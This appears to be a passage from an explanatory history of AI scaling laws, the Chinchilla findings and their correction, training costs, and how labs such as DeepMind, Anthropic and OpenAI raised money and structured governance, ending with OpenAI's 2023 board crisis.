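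Branwen took GPT-3 as strong evidence for what Branwen called the scaling hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, once researchers have a design that scales, such as the Transformer, they only need to train larger versions on more data for increasingly intelligent behaviour to emerge. Branwen argued that predicting text well enough eventually requires reasoning about what the text describes, so a large enough model has to learn to reason. Branwen had expected the gains to run out by about 100 billion parameters and admitted to being surprised.

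The essay exaggerates one piece of evidence. Branwen writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. Correcting the mistake does not weaken Branwen's argument much and, if anything, makes GPT-3's gain in ability more striking, because it came with a smaller fall in loss.

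Sceptics could accept the power law and still reject the conclusion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that GPT-3 had learned how people use words rather than how the world works, and that more data would make it more fluent but not more trustworthy. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but that these models would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities and would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not.

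Brown and colleagues were more cautious than Branwen. They wrote that scaling up pure text prediction would probably hit limits, because the training treats every token as equally important and gives the model no experience of the physical world. They suggested adding images, reinforcement learning and training on human judgements.

The forecast about abstract reasoning was badly wrong, since language models now solve hard mathematical problems. That does not prove Branwen right about scaling alone, because labs also added the methods that Brown and colleagues had suggested. GPT-3 was strong evidence that the loss would keep falling as predicted, and good evidence that new abilities could come with the lower loss, but it could not show how far either trend would go.

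Branwen also asked why richer labs had not built GPT-3 first. It cost about $5 million to train, which Google could easily have afforded, and Branwen concludes that Google's researchers lacked conviction. In this account, DeepMind expected to build intelligence from many separate algorithms, while Google's other main AI group, Google Brain, cared too much about practical uses. OpenAI had no rich parent company, so it had to change its corporate form to raise money for its bet on scale. If this is right, building GPT-3 took conviction as well as money. But Branwen was an outsider and offers little direct evidence of what the labs' leaders believed.

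Competitors did follow. In a 2022 sequel, Branwen lists large models from DeepMind, Google Brain and others, and complains that critics had gone from dismissing scaling to calling it "boringly obvious".

### Chinchilla and the underestimate of data

Most of these models copied GPT-3's proportions as well as its method. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind listed the largest ones alongside their own new model, Chinchilla. The last column is calculated from the other two.

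| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best use of a given amount of compute. In one experiment they fixed the compute and varied the model size. A model that was too small could not learn enough from its text, and one that was too large used up the compute before it had trained on enough text, so the best size lay in between. They repeated this for nine amounts of compute to see how the best size changed.

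"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a lab should make the model about 3.2 times larger and use 3.2 times as much text. Under Kaplan's rule, it would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. The difference grows with the budget. With 100 times the compute, the model would be 29 times larger under Kaplan's rule and 10 times larger under the new one.

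Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to how training runs end. Labs usually reduce the size of the training steps gradually over a run, and a model does best if the steps become small just as the run finishes. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and took some readings partway through, when the steps were still large, which made short runs look worse than they should have. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

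Researchers have since found another cause, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). Kaplan's team did not count the table that converts tokens into numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-3, that table holds about 39 million of the 125 million parameters, but in the largest it holds less than half a percent. Leaving it out understates the size of small models more than that of large ones, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

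DeepMind tested the new rule on a full-sized model, Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as its previous large model, Gopher, but had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It scored higher than Gopher in 51 subjects and lower in four. On other tests, some of its advantage might have come from test material in its larger training set, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on tests like MMLU, where they thought this less likely. They had only two large models to compare, but the result matched the prediction from their small experiments.

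### The formula and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues also summarised their experiments in a single formula:

loss ≈ E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for limited parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. A lab can compare the two penalties to see whether it should use a larger model or more data.

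The published formula had a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that it implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20, which DeepMind's other two methods supported. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 training runs from one of DeepMind's charts by converting the position and colour of each dot back into numbers. The published formula fitted these runs badly, and its margins of error were so narrow that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 runs to justify them.

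The contradiction had two causes. DeepMind had rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data penalty about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The program that searched for the best values had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them. One of the original researchers confirmed this. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the values as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These give about 20 tokens per parameter, which removed the contradiction and supported the way DeepMind had trained Chinchilla.

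The corrected formula shows where Gopher went wrong, but only roughly, because both models are much larger than the ones used to estimate the formula. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Part of the predicted loss | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| From limited parameters | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| From limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total | 2.000 | 1.974 |

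Gopher's shortage of training text raised its loss far more than its shortage of parameters did. By the same formula, a model with about 46 billion parameters trained on 920 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with half the training compute, and would have needed a sixth as much compute for each token it served to users. Small differences in loss can also matter a great deal. In the table, Chinchilla's predicted loss is just 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but its MMLU score was 7.6 percentage points higher.

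So the field had accepted the importance of compute and then used much of it inefficiently for two years. Despite the Baidu team's warning about data in 2017, other labs followed Kaplan's results, which seemed to show that increasing model size helped more than adding data. The new rule made text scarce. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, more than 40 times the whole collection that OpenAI had assembled for GPT-3.

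A lab that expects many users may want to train on even more text per parameter than this. The corrected formula implies that a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, could match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but serving each token would take half as much. After serving about 2.5 trillion tokens, the smaller model would have used less compute in total.

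### What a lab could now promise its funders

Sutskever's 2017 email had given a $10 billion estimate without a calculation. Three years later, a lab could train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and show a funder the forecast loss of a large model before paying to train it. In DeepMind's fixed-compute experiments, the largest runs used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half a percent of the compute for Gopher. The experiments were enough to predict that a model much smaller than Gopher would do better with the same training compute.

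This made a large training run look more like a big engineering project. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one participant in a 2020 workshop on GPT-3 compared such a run to a particle accelerator experiment, because both need large teams with many kinds of expertise. A funder still had to worry about bugs and bad data, but much less about whether a larger model would be better.

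The forecasts covered only the loss. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted when GPT-3's new abilities would appear, or who could say which abilities a lower loss would bring next. Competitive forecasters did not do much better. In 2021, 73 of them predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla beat the June 2023 figure 15 months early.

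The loss also doesn't measure how much harm a model might do. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 samples of text from Chinchilla and compared them with samples from Gopher. An automatic classifier gave them almost the same average toxicity scores, 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, so Chinchilla was the better model but no less toxic. No scaling law covered other kinds of harm either.

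The formulas do not predict revenue. A lab could predict its model's loss correctly and still find that customers would not pay enough to cover the cost, or that a competitor had trained an equally good model. Those are risks for shareholders to take rather than lenders, so the scaling laws gave labs a better case for raising equity than for borrowing.

The scaling laws also implied that labs would have to keep raising more money. If computing prices stayed the same, a lab that had spent $5 million on a model like GPT-3 would need $50 million for the next 11% cut in loss, and $500 million for the one after that.

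### The rising cost of training runs

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues of Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the leading models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The paper put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about $40 million. That figure covers energy and only the part of the hardware's useful life that the run used, so a lab that had to buy the chips would have needed far more money up front.

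In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to track the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which would make it about $400 million in 2023 dollars. That is roughly a doubling every year. If this growth continues, the record will pass $1 billion around the end of 2027, close to what Cottier and colleagues projected.

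Twofold growth is hard to reconcile with the 3.5-fold annual rise in training costs in Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. If GPT-3's $5 million had grown 3.5-fold every year since 2020, a leading run in 2026 would cost about $9 billion. Labs now disclose little about their largest models, so the record in the database may be too low, but the true figure would have to be more than 20 times higher to close the gap. The slower rate seems safer for estimating the cost of single runs.

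Labs' total spending has grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A $400 million training run would be about 4% of that quarter's spending. The rest has to cover experiments, other models and the computing that customers use, and labs must often commit to this spending years before they know what customers will want.

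## How other labs paid for compute, 2014 to 2025

OpenAI's rivals faced the same rising costs but paid for them in other ways. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014, before training runs became expensive. Anthropic took billions of dollars from two cloud companies without giving them voting rights. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI raised money from private investors, and in 2024 each lost its leaders to a much larger company.

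### DeepMind's sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and paid for its first years with venture capital. In January 2014 Google agreed to buy the whole company. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) put the price at more than $500 million, while a later news report carried by Euronext put it at around $650 million.

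Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 partly for the money that research would need. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on a biography by Sebastian Mallaby, says he knew at the time that the race would depend on who could afford to keep going. But this account appeared twelve years later, when it was widely known how expensive AI had become. At the time of the sale, DeepMind's best-known program had learned to play old Atari video games, using a single GPU per game. In interviews after the sale, Hassabis recalled Google co-founder Larry Page arguing that DeepMind would get further by using what Google had already built than by spending years building its own company. So Hassabis wanted to stop raising money and do research, and he might well have wanted that even if training had stayed cheap.

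DeepMind soon began using Google's hardware. Its Go program used 5,000 GPUs, about eight times as many as OpenAI had in total in July 2017. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also covered DeepMind's losses, which were £477 million in 2019 according to its British accounts. All of DeepMind's revenue that year came from other Alphabet companies. Alphabet also cancelled £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019, more than Google had paid for the lab. An independent startup would have had to sell a lot of shares to cover losses and debts of that size.

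In return, DeepMind's founders gave up all their votes and got promises instead. Efrati reported that Google agreed to set up an ethics board to make sure nobody abused the technology, and the founders said Google had also agreed not to use it for military purposes. Google never published a list of the board's members. As far as anyone outside the company knows, the board held no shares and could not appoint or remove directors, so it had influence only if Google chose to listen to it.

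### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders soon wanted some of their control back. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's time at Google told Reuters (2025) that the founders had tried to shield the lab from corporate interference, and that Hassabis had worked for several years to spin it off or at least have it run independently.

*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Alphabet called off talks with DeepMind's leaders in late April 2021. The leaders had proposed several arrangements, including a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. After the talks ended, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

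According to a press account quoted in the forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, DeepMind's founders argued that no "single corporate entity" should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google replied that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. Brockman and Sutskever had objected to Musk's terms in 2017 on grounds similar to the founders', though they were worried about control by a single person.

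This is unusually direct evidence that money determined who controlled a lab, although it comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources. Google would have given up a great deal, because a nonprofit could not have paid it any profits. The founders also had little to bargain with. Google owned the shares, and if the founders left, they could not take the computers with them. An independent DeepMind would also have needed somebody else to cover losses of nearly half a billion pounds a year.

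But Google might have refused to make DeepMind independent even if AI research had been cheap. It had bought the whole company for $650 million, and few owners give up something that expensive. The cost of compute made independence harder to regain, but the founders had already lost their legal right to it when they sold the company in 2014.

In April 2023 Google tied DeepMind more closely to the rest of the company by merging it with Google Brain, and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined group. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. According to the report carried by Euronext, ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, had caught Google off guard.

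Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis said in *Google DeepMind* (2023) that merging DeepMind and Brain would speed up progress and make AI systems safer. Pichai said the combined team would have "the computational resources of Google" behind it. In his own message, Hassabis spoke of combining talent with computing power, but also gave simpler decision-making and closer collaboration as reasons. Both labs had been training their own large language models, Gopher and Chinchilla at DeepMind and PaLM at Brain. The scaling laws imply that this was wasteful, since a company that wants one very good model does better to put its chips into a single large run than to divide them between two teams.

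Google's ownership also meant that DeepMind's staff could not get shares in their own lab. Nolan (2026), in *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, reports that several leading researchers left in 2026, and that engineers attributed this partly to rivals that could offer shares before going public. That August, Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair, and the person who now runs the lab reports directly to Pichai. Several engineers told Nolan they feared the separation between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

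### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed, according to Guo, Ao and colleagues in *Anthropic*. His co-founders included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on the scaling laws, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Amodei has said that the group believed more compute would keep making models better, with "almost no end to this". He has said they also believed that scaling would not give the models good values, so somebody had to work on that as well.

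People disagree about why they left. Guo and colleagues cite a report that the split followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, and write that some staff feared industry would capture the lab. Amodei has since denied that the Microsoft deal or commercialisation was the reason, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. His account fits Anthropic's later decision to take much more money from cloud companies than OpenAI had in 2019.

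Anthropic's founders expected more compute to keep bringing benefits, so they also expected to keep paying for more of it. They therefore never tried to make Anthropic a nonprofit, and set it up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation.

Anthropic's first investors were mostly rich individuals, several of whom cared about AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded safety research for years, led a $124 million round in May 2021. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, of which about $500 million came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried.

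FTX went bankrupt seven months later, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing its customers' money. FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, so whoever bought them would have no say in how to run the company. If they had carried votes, the bankruptcy could have been disastrous for Anthropic's governance, since a bankrupt company's assets go to the highest bidder. The administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's creditors.

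The two rounds came to $704 million, and Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 alone, according to Epoch AI. That spring, Anthropic said in a fundraising document obtained by TechCrunch that it would need to spend $1 billion on a single new model over the next 18 months. It also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 or 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. After FTX collapsed, Anthropic knew few other people who shared its worries about AI and could invest $500 million. Google, which had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, invested $550 million in early 2023.

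### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic planned from the start to take investors' money without letting investors choose most of its board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first funding round in 2021. It revised the idea over the next two years and announced it in 2023 as the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

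Anthropic created a new class of shares, Class T, that only the trust can hold. These shares have very little financial value, but they let the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would at first choose one of the five directors, then two, and eventually three, a majority.

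Each step takes effect after a set time or once Anthropic has raised a set amount of money, and Anthropic said that the trustees would have their majority within four years in any case. New investment could therefore give the trustees more say over the board, whereas at most startups a large investment gives the investors more. Anthropic also created a seat for a director whom the investors elect. By the end of 2025 the trustees had chosen two of the five directors, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, who had each co-founded a large technology company.

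None of the five trustees may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board picked the first five after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their own successors for one-year terms, and must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before choosing them. Two of the original five left within a year of the announcement, and Anthropic later said that two more had left, leaving only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, from that group.

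The trustees must use their power to make Anthropic balance stockholders' interests with those of the public, but the public cannot sue them if they fail to. Morley and colleagues write that only the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, can enforce the trust agreement. The trustees also depend on Anthropic for information. They can ask for anything reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may withhold some information, such as confidential customer data.

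The main objection is that stockholders can change the trust, or take away its powers, without the trustees' consent if a supermajority (well over half of the votes) agrees. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that this might make the trust powerless, and complained that Anthropic had not said how large the supermajority must be. Anthropic gave no figure in its 2023 announcement.

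Anthropic replies that the trust is an experiment, and that such experiments rarely go right on the first try. If the trustees behaved badly, somebody would need a way to stop them. The required supermajority also rises as the trust gains power, because Anthropic expects by then to have less need for changes and more at stake. Morley and colleagues say the provision is also meant to protect stockholders, so it is partly a concession to investors.

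The strength of this protection depends on who owns the voting shares. In a hypothetical example, founders and staff hold half of the votes, and each funding round gives new investors a fifth of all votes. The insiders' share falls to 40% after the first round, then to 32%, 25.6%, 20.5% and 16.4% after the next four. If an override needs 75% of the votes, the insiders can block it after the third round but not after the fourth. If the threshold has risen to 85%, they can still block it after the fifth.

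Nonvoting shares solve this problem because Anthropic can sell any number of them without diluting anyone's votes. This makes it hard for outside investors to override the trustees on their own. The shares protect the trust less if the founders and investors agree. For example, both might want to release a profitable model that the directors chosen by the trustees think is dangerous, and together they could have enough votes to override the trustees.

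### Money and computing without votes

Amazon became Anthropic's largest backer. It announced an investment of up to $4 billion in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024. All $8 billion was in convertible notes. The notes convert into nonvoting preferred stock, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, which cites one of Amazon's quarterly reports.

Google also received nonvoting shares. According to court filings that became public in 2025, it owned 14% of Anthropic and had no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. The UK's competition regulator had concluded in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

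In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered the companies in three such partnerships to hand over documents. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), combines those documents, many of them redacted or anonymised, with press reports of the sums involved.

| Partnership | Invested by the cloud company | Cloud spending promised by the lab |
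|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise that came with the second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic promised to spend at least as much with Amazon as Amazon had first invested, and more with Google than Google had invested. FTC staff call this circular spending. In November 2025, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

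The investments cost the cloud companies money because the computing they supplied to the labs was expensive to provide. Suppose a provider invests $4 billion, the lab spends all of it on the provider's cloud, and each dollar of service costs the provider 60 cents to supply. The provider has then paid $2.4 billion for shares priced at $4 billion, a 40 percent discount. The lab might have bought the same computing from that provider without the investment, and it can meet its commitment over several years, partly with money from its own customers.

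The cloud companies saw advantages in these partnerships. One listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for partnering. Another wrote that it could resell the hardware or use it for its own work if its partner ran out of money. FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked, though at least one company has said publicly that separate teams negotiated the two.

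OpenAI's accounts for 2025 give an idea of how much money a lab can send back to its investor. Cape Fear Advisors, relying on press reports of the audited figures, write that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of this, roughly $16 billion, to Microsoft. That is more than Microsoft had invested in OpenAI from 2019 to 2024. Some of it was probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than payment for computing.

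The labs mainly wanted compute from their partners. Amodei said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the figure would move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Judging by Epoch AI's database, this now looks too high for a single training run, but a lab that believed it would have wanted a supplier as well as an investor. AI chips were so scarce in 2023 that some developers waited months for them, and a lab with cash but no supplier could have been left without enough. The partners also gave discounts, some much larger than those they advertise to the public.

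The providers had their own reasons to want a partner. One had accepted the argument about scale, writing that the quality of AI was "mostly constrained" by the computing available for training. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" to learning how to build leading models itself. The shares also turned out to be an excellent investment. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the value of its stakes in private companies by $12.3 billion, mostly because of Anthropic. That increase was more than Amazon had paid for its Anthropic stake.

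A company can also influence a lab without holding any votes. In at least one of the three partnerships, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before the cloud company could offer it too. At least one let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one promised advance notice of important decisions. The cloud companies also received technical and financial information that they could use to build competing products. FTC staff warned that contracts and technical barriers might make it harder for the labs to switch providers. The staff did not try to measure how much influence these arrangements gave the cloud companies, and they noted that the rights differed between partnerships and that companies had not always used them.

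Having two large suppliers gave Anthropic some protection. If either Amazon or Google made unreasonable demands, Anthropic could move some of its work to the other. OpenAI had no such alternative for years, because Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider.

### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

In 2024, three other labs gave up training the largest models through similar deals. In each, a big technology company hired the founders and some of the staff, and paid to license the lab's technology. The lab stayed in business under new management, and some or all of the payment went to its investors. Because the big company bought no shares, it could hope to avoid the review by competition authorities that an ordinary takeover might bring.

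Inflection was able to get compute. Suleyman left Google and started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, who had sat on OpenAI's board. It too was a public benefit corporation. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and it said it was building a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's best GPUs. Nine months later Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the 70 employees left for Microsoft, which reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, nearly all of it for a licence.

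Inflection lacked revenue. Its chatbot, Pi, was free and much less popular than ChatGPT, so the company would have had to ask investors to pay for the next cluster when the last one had produced little. Suleyman also got a job running Microsoft's consumer AI business, which gave him far more users than Pi had. The UK regulator decided that hiring a team in this way could count as a merger, and then allowed the deal.

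Adept gave the clearest statement that money was the problem. David Luan, a former head of engineering at OpenAI, co-founded it in 2022 to build AI agents that use software the way an office worker does, and it raised about $415 million. When Luan and several colleagues moved to Amazon in June 2024, Adept said that if it had kept training its own general models, it would have had to devote significant attention to fundraising rather than to its agents. This resembles the reason Hassabis gave for selling DeepMind ten years earlier, though by 2024 a lab needed hundreds of millions of dollars just to take part. Adept's explanation is plausible, although it had an interest in blaming the funding market rather than its own product.

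Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, and Daniel De Freitas started Character.AI after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built there. The company let people talk to invented characters, and by 2024 about 20 million people used it every month. In August 2024 the two founders went back to Google with around 30 employees. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, about 14 times what Character.AI had raised from investors.

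Character.AI then stopped trying to train leading models. Its interim chief executive told the *Financial Times* that doing so had become "insanely expensive", even for a startup with a very large budget. That cost explains why the remaining company changed its plans, but not the price Google paid. A lab that had simply run out of money would have sold for much less, and most reports said Google mainly wanted Shazeer, who went on to help lead its Gemini models. According to Nolan, Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later.

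The three labs could also have raised more money. All three had respected founders and rich investors, and Anthropic, which had similar costs, raised money throughout the same year. But by then Anthropic had one of the best models available and a fast-growing business selling access to it. For a lab with neither, the cost of staying competitive was a reason to sell, and an offer from Microsoft, Amazon or Google also included the computers it needed.

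### Who held the votes

The table covers the main labs up to 2025, or up to the 2024 deals for the last three.

| Lab | Main source of capital | Who held the votes | Limit on investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, after 2014 | Google | Google and its parent, Alphabet | None beyond Google's promises |
| OpenAI, after 2019 | Microsoft and venture investors | The nonprofit's board | A cap on profits, and no vote on the nonprofit's directors |
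| Anthropic | Rich individuals and FTX, then Amazon, Google and venture investors | Holders of voting shares, with the trustees electing a growing part of the board | No votes for Amazon, Google or FTX; one board seat for later investors |
| Inflection | Microsoft, Nvidia and rich individuals | Founders and investors, in proportions that are not public | A PBC's duty to balance interests |
| Adept | Venture investors | Founders and investors, in proportions that are not public | None known |
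| Character.AI | Venture investors | Founders and investors, in proportions that are not public | None known |

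## OpenAI's board crisis and the end of the profit cap, 2023 to 2025

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to invest roughly $10 billion more in OpenAI. This brought its total investment to about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). In planning documents from the time, Microsoft aimed for a return of $92 billion, about seven times its money.

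Microsoft now supplied most of OpenAI's capital and nearly all of its computers, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no vote on who ran the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive without consulting Microsoft, but had to take him back within four days.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. They said publicly that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board (O'Brien, 2023). The four were Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

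Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* transcribes a 2024 interview in which Toner gave a fuller account. She said that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he lied to other directors in October 2023 to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. That month two executives told the directors about their own experiences with Altman, using the phrase "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots. The four concluded that they could no longer believe Altman, and because he was their main source of information about the company, they did not see how they could supervise it.

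Testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI mostly supports this account. According to Newsday, Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns, and that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. Sutskever said he had been thinking about them for about a year, Bloomberg Government reports. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth. McCauley told the jury that Altman had falsely claimed OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the launch of a model in India without a safety review, according to The Next Web. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

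The dispute began over honesty and oversight. None of these directors gave the cost of computing or the division of profits as a reason, and money mainly affected how the dispute ended.

### Why the dismissal failed

Microsoft soon announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reports. Over 95% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter asking the board both to reinstate Altman and to resign, and warned that they might otherwise join him at Microsoft. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair.

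Nobody legally overruled the directors, since investors had no vote and employees could not elect a new board. But employees could quit, and Microsoft owned the data centres OpenAI used and had a licence to use its technology. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI, but OpenAI would have had few people to run it, and its supplier would have become its main competitor.

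Money influenced some of the employees. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, in which investors would buy employees' shares for cash, and Toner said some people were about to make a lot of money from it. But she also said many loved their team, feared retaliation from Altman, or had heard the company would collapse unless he returned. OpenAI's lawyers write in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that there is "zero support" for the claim that the staff acted only for financial gain.

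Almost any organisation would struggle if 95% of its staff threatened to leave. But compute was so expensive that only a few companies had enough chips for these employees to continue the same work. This made Microsoft's offer a more serious threat to the board than one from an ordinary startup would have been.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, Altman's removal resulted from a breakdown in trust between him and the old board. WilmerHale found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

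According to the summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This seems to conflict with Toner's account, since safety processes were one of her examples. Both could be right if the directors objected to Altman misinforming them about safety rather than to any particular product. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI never released the full report.

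### Why investors wanted ordinary shares

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* (Hays, 2024) calls this the largest venture capital round in history. OpenAI's lawyers later told California's attorney general that its recent investments were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". Press reports said that investors in the October round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. The Japanese company SoftBank led the next round, of up to $40 billion, and said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

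The profit cap mattered more to these investors than it had to the first ones, because the new investors paid a far higher price and OpenAI had planned lower caps for later rounds. Suppose an investor paid $1.57 billion for 1% of OpenAI in October 2024, with a hypothetical cap of ten times their investment. They could receive at most $15.7 billion, so if they kept the full 1%, they would receive nothing from any profits OpenAI paid out beyond $1.57 trillion.

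Capped stakes are also hard to price. An ordinary share is worth a fixed fraction of the company, but the value of a capped stake depends on its own cap, everyone else's caps, and how much OpenAI pays out. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's licence, so investors could not count on a return from the product they were paying to build.

OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part because of the structure. The claim served OpenAI's interests, and the lawyers gave no names or amounts. The conditions attached to the funding are better evidence, because investors insisted on them while putting billions of dollars at risk.

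### The plan of December 2024 and its critics

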